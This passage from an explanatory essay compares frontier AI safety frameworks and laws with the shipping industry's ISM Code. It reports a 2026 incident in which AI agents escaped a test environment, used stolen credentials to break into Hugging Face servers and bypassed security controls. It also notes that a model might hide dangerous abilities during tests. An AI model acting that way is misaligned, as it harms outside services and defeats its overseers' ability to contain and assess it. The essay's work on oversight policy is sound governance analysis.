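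The first two figures are very hard to estimate, which may be why companies avoid such calculations. Stelling and colleagues assessed how well the 12 companies defined the risk they would accept, and all scored below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

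The ISM Code does not require ship managers to set such a threshold either. But a mistake in a ballast tank mainly endangers the people who enter it, while an AI developer that sets a lenient threshold may be accepting a risk on behalf of people who have never used its product.

### Which laws require a framework

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable of posing such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the criteria in the code's safety and security chapter, and must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can evaluate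 a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and update it every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the framework must cover governance, cybersecurity and the risks of models that a company uses only internally. Companies can redact trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity or national security. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers send regulators quarterly summaries and report certain incidents.

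New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Ship companies face the same kind of rule, since auditors check them against their own manuals. A developer with a vague framework may therefore run less legal risk than one with a precise framework, even if both behave identically.

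In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a reluctant firm carries out its plan only if P₂, the expected penalty for not doing so, is greater than the cost. Suppose a safeguard would delay a new model and cost the developer $50 million. In California, P₂ for a single violation cannot exceed $1 million, even if the state is certain to find out. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million. A one-in-ten chance of that fine makes P₂ $60 million, which is more than the safeguard would cost.

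This calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, and some developers would adopt the safeguard without any penalty. But a safety law is most useful where a company would not otherwise act, and California's fine is small for companies of this size.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The agreement says that governments might later turn these steps into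 law. President Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves the companies free to decide what it requires.

### The ISM Code and AI frameworks, part by part

Most of this research draws on industries other than shipping. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) covers nuclear energy, aviation software, health care and cybersecurity. Its one maritime example is a 1932 American ruling that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though tugs commonly sailed without one. The court weighed the cost of a receiver against the value of the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can gain legal force in the same way, because courts consider what is reasonable as well as what is usual. The judge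 in the Eurasian Dream case similarly expected ISM-style documents from a ship that did not yet need ISM certificates.

Neither group compares AI frameworks with the ISM Code. The comparison below is based on the Code's requirements, the AI laws and Stelling and colleagues' findings about the 12 frameworks.

| Part | Ship safety management | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written system | A company manual that auditors read | A framework that the company publishes, with some redactions |
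| Accountable person | A designated person ashore with direct access to top management | Eight of the 12 frameworks mention no executive risk officer |
| Risk assessment | All risks the company has identified | Mostly a short list of severe risks |
| Incident reporting | Accidents, hazardous situations and non-conformities, reported to the company | Serious incidents, reported to governments |
| Internal review | Internal audits at least every 12 months | Yearly updates in California; seven of the 12 frameworks give internal auditors no role |
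| Outside certification | Certificates for the company and each ship, after audits | None |
| Power to stop operation | Auditors and port inspectors can keep a ship in port | The company's own promise to pause; the European Commission can restrict sales |

AI developers are more open than shipping companies about their written safety systems. A shipping company shows its manual to auditors, inspectors and sometimes a court, but does not normally publish it. Anyone can compare AI developers' frameworks, and researchers can see when a company weakens a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear explanation. They recommended that companies publish a log that explains each change.

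The ISM Code is stronger than AI safety frameworks on designating an accountable person, although its requirements are modest. The median AI company scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The European code now requires signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company, which may lead more of them to create such posts.

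In both systems, risk assessment depends on the company noticing a hazard, and no duty applies until it does. Most of the 12 AI companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A developer can test carefully whether its model helps with biological weapons and still miss a danger that is not on its list of risks. The Code has the same gap, but a ship's officer can usually draw on a century of accidents to identify hazards.

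AI laws go further than the Code in requiring developers to report some incidents directly to governments. The Code requires a company to investigate its accidents and near misses, but other rules set out which accidents it must report to its flag state. The AI laws' threshold for reporting is high, however. In SB 53 as enacted, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury, a catastrophic harm or a marked increase in the risk of one. A developer could therefore comply without telling outsiders about the small failures from which it and its competitors might learn.

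The AI laws also have nothing like a Document of Compliance. A ship cannot legally trade without certificates, which require a visit from an auditor. An AI developer can publish a framework and release a model before any outsider has checked whether the developer follows the framework. The European code asks signatories to use independent evaluators when testing most new models, but those evaluators assess the model's dangers and do not certify the company's management.

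The White House agreement could eventually fill this gap, but it does not appear to settle who would choose the auditors or what standard they would apply. Shipping companies choose and pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. IMO's panel also found that one classification society recorded non-conformities in five times as many audits as another, and AI auditors without a common standard could differ at least as much.

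### Who can stop a model

An auditor or a port inspector can keep an unsafe ship in port without the owner's consent, but AI developers usually decide for themselves whether to hold back an unsafe system.

Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The frameworks often do not make clear who has the final say. Under the ISM Code, a ship's master has clear "overriding authority" on safety, although masters do not always feel able to use it. A similar rule for AI would name a person who could stop a training run without needing commercial managers to agree.

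Competition makes it harder for AI companies to keep promises to pause. Several companies measure the risk of their models relative to models that competitors have already released. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed an earlier promise to pause unilaterally.

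There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, since the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues. But if each company is free to follow the least careful one, standards can fall everywhere even though every company keeps to its framework. Shipping had a similar problem when owners moved to flags with looser rules, and coastal states responded by inspecting a share of the foreign ships in their ports under common standards. The European Commission's new powers are the closest equivalent for AI, because they depend on where a company sells its models, not where it is headquartered.

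SB 53 gives California no power to block a release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, included prohibitions on deployment, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

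### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Each of the 780 scores came with quotations and a suggestion for improvement.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best performer on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% for its board and 0% for its auditors, and another scored the reverse, both would average 40%, but the peer ceiling would be 80%.

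| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |

The large gap in governance is important because companies can appoint a risk officer or give internal auditors a role without solving any technical problems first, and at least one competitor has already promised most of what the criteria require. Even the highest scores for risk analysis are low, which suggests a different problem, that the best performers have not yet worked out how to do it.

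The scores are limited evidence. SaferAI took its criteria from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment. Other experts might choose different criteria or weights. The assessment covers whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company can also do careful work that its framework does not mention, or promise careful work and not do it.

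In this respect, the assessment is closer to IMO's audits of classification rules than to an ISM audit. Stelling and colleagues read the frameworks but did not visit the companies to see whether people follow them. Even a score of 100% would not show whether the system works in practice or exists only on paper, the question port inspectors asked in 2007.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks with international risk management standards. It found that the frameworks have practical features designed for AI, such as capability thresholds and set occasions for testing. But they often leave out basic matters, including how the company defines risk, why it chose a threshold and what a test result implies about the likelihood of harm. The international standards cover these matters more systematically, but are often abstract and change slowly.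 The paper recommended combining the two.

The ISM Code combined ship safety management with quality management by taking some of its structure from ISO 9000. AI companies that follow this example could also end up with false records, as shipping has.

### Do companies follow them?

Much less is known about compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to the frameworks' short history, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standardised external audits. It cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures that show where content came from, such as watermarks, and worst on protecting the files that contain a trained model. Protecting those files is the more important safeguard against theft, and outsiders can see much less of it than of measures like watermarks.

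A serious incident in July 2026 gave a better view of what happens inside a developer. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

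There were other break-ins besides the one at Hugging Face. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations by 30 September. The notices covered cases in which OpenAI's models had bypassed security controls, may have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

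These notices show that OpenAI was willing to look for failures and tell the people affected. They also show how little the law required. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the agents' hack of Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The incident resembled a ferry sailing with its doors open and arriving safely, as Townsend's ships had done before the Herald capsized.

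The European code's list of reportable incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so a similar event would more likely be reportable under it. California has other ways to act, and its attorney general opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Such an investigation can uncover much more than a routine report, but only after officials learn that something went wrong.

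### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

Duball reports that OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that on 9 October the company added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe the violations in detail.

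The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak wrote that close contact with outside investigators was essential to the work, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while this one was under way. He said separately that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job.

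Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, meaning people can check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He said he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she could read because she had helped with recruiting. She said that she had asked the company to remove her access, that it had failed to do so, and that she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three denied leaking information about new model designs to the press.

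Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence they would need to judge. A developer has good reason to control information about its security weaknesses, especially during an investigation, and an employee who works on safety can still break a legitimate rule. The researchers, too, have an obvious interest in having their account believed.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear, which matters for any reporting system. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, so that nobody has to guess. An ISM auditor would normally expect a company to have written procedures and defined responsibilities for such an important task. If OpenAI already had them, as it maintains, publishing the relevant parts would probably reassure its staff more than another statement about trust.

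Korbak and colleagues worried that the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, since seafarers hid mistakes even from companies that had promised not to blame them. Even a justified dismissal can have this effect, because colleagues may know only that someone who handled safety reports has lost their job. No published data yet show whether OpenAI's staff now report less.

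Access to senior people did not protect the researchers. Balesni said he was already in touch with the board and top executives, the kind of access the ISM Code gives a designated person ashore. The Code does not protect a designated person from dismissal either, and IMO's panel recommended in 2024 that the Code should at least protect masters who report breaches. On paper, California's law goes further by prohibiting retaliation against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to people with the relevant responsibilities inside the company.

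However, the law does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. An employee who answers an evaluator's questions may therefore be less protected than one who writes to the attorney general, although the employee talking to the evaluator is more likely to prevent an accident. Winshell (2025) also reported, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that late amendments narrowed who could claim protection.

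The dispute also showed how much outside evaluation depends on the developer. Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and the researchers urged the company to keep that promise. Port inspectors, by contrast, do not need such a promise to board a ship. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed.

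### The case for management-based AI rules

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum apply to AI the theory of management-based regulation that Coglianese developed with Lazer. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. Regulators should instead use something like a dog's leash, which leaves room to move but works only if someone holds it. This approach depends heavily on the regulator, so a company that writes its own plan without outside oversight does not meet its requirements.

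Schuett and colleagues made a related proposal in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Governments would first require developers to follow broad safety principles, while supervising them closely and quickly building up their own expertise. As officials learned which practices work, they could turn more of the principles into specific rules.

Governments had been writing detailed rules on lifeboats, fire pumps and hulls for about 80 years when they added the ISM Code, which requires shipping companies to have safety management systems. AI regulators who start with safety management, before detailed rules exist, have to use companies' safety plans to work out what those rules should be.

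In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the difficulty of timing regulation as a central reason for SB 53. Governments that act early may lock in poor rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to avoid both problems by making companies disclose evidence about risks and safeguards, which governments can check and use for later rules. The American Enterprise Institute's report similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

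Kierans and colleagues also argue that good documentation could benefit developers. It makes it easier for a careful company to prove in court that it acted reasonably, and insurers and lenders may reward it. In aviation, they argue, detailed records and outside validation have not prevented innovation, partly because these practices reduce uncertainty about who is liable. However, the owners of the CMA CGM Libra had a proper system and still bore the consequences of their officers' mistake.

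### The case against

Critics of SB 53 mostly object to how little verification it requires, not to the idea that companies should plan. Stanford Law School's analysis concluded that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions, while catastrophic risks call for verified compliance and institutions able to enforce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough."

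Singer and colleagues are more optimistic about the design but accept part of this criticism. They want California to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case strongly supports the second recommendation.

A deeper objection is that formal compliance can hide danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found people in Japan's nuclear industry overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while following official procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. False permits and checklists on ships are a more ordinary example. An AI company could complete every test in its framework on time and still avoid an experiment whose result might delay a release.

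Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules suit industries where firms vary and results are hard to measure. AI only partly fits this description. Results are hard to measure because nobody can directly observe how close a model came to helping someone build a weapon. But the firms do not vary much. A dozen companies that train similar models with similar methods are much more alike than a small freighter company and a cruise line. The better reason to avoid prescriptive rules for AI is that the models change so quickly.

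### Where the comparison breaks down

A ship whose company manages safety badly still has lifeboats, watertight doors and a hull that a classification society has checked. AI has few comparable technical rules, so a safety framework has to provide most of the protection that SOLAS and classification rules provide for a ship. A failure of management could therefore be more serious at an AI developer than at a shipping company.

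Detailed rules also help inspectors judge management. If a fire pump fails although the log records a successful test, the inspector has reason to doubt how the ship is managed. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to rerun one of the developer's safety tests. A fire pump works the same whether or not an inspector is present, but Stelling and colleagues warn that an advanced model might hide dangerous abilities during a test. A good result is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a pump.

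Shipping also has more accidents to learn from. It has tens of thousands of ships and nearly 3,000 reported incidents a year, yet researchers still struggle to isolate the Code's effect. The numbers in AI are far smaller. Suppose 12 developers each have a 5% chance of a major incident in any year. The expected total over ten years would be six incidents, or three if safety frameworks halved the risk. Even if the frameworks had no effect, there would be about a 15% chance of three or fewer. Ten years of data would therefore not be enough to show whether the frameworks worked, and the technology would have changed greatly by then.

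Stelling and colleagues give a more worrying reason not to rely on accidents. Some harms from AI might be global or irreversible, leaving no second chance to correct a mistake. This is a good argument for acting on warnings. OpenAI's 100 incident notices suggest that smaller failures are already common enough to study. Reports of these failures could serve the same purpose as near-miss reports on ships if developers wrote them in a common format and shared them with competitors.

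The small number of developers also makes close inspection easier. Port inspectors have to choose from thousands of ships and may spend only a few hours on each one they inspect. A government could visit every leading AI developer several times a year, or keep staff there permanently. It would have to recruit people who can question the developers' engineers, although companies can pay such people more. Otherwise its staff could end up like the American meat inspectors, who were always on site but could not judge a plant's plan.
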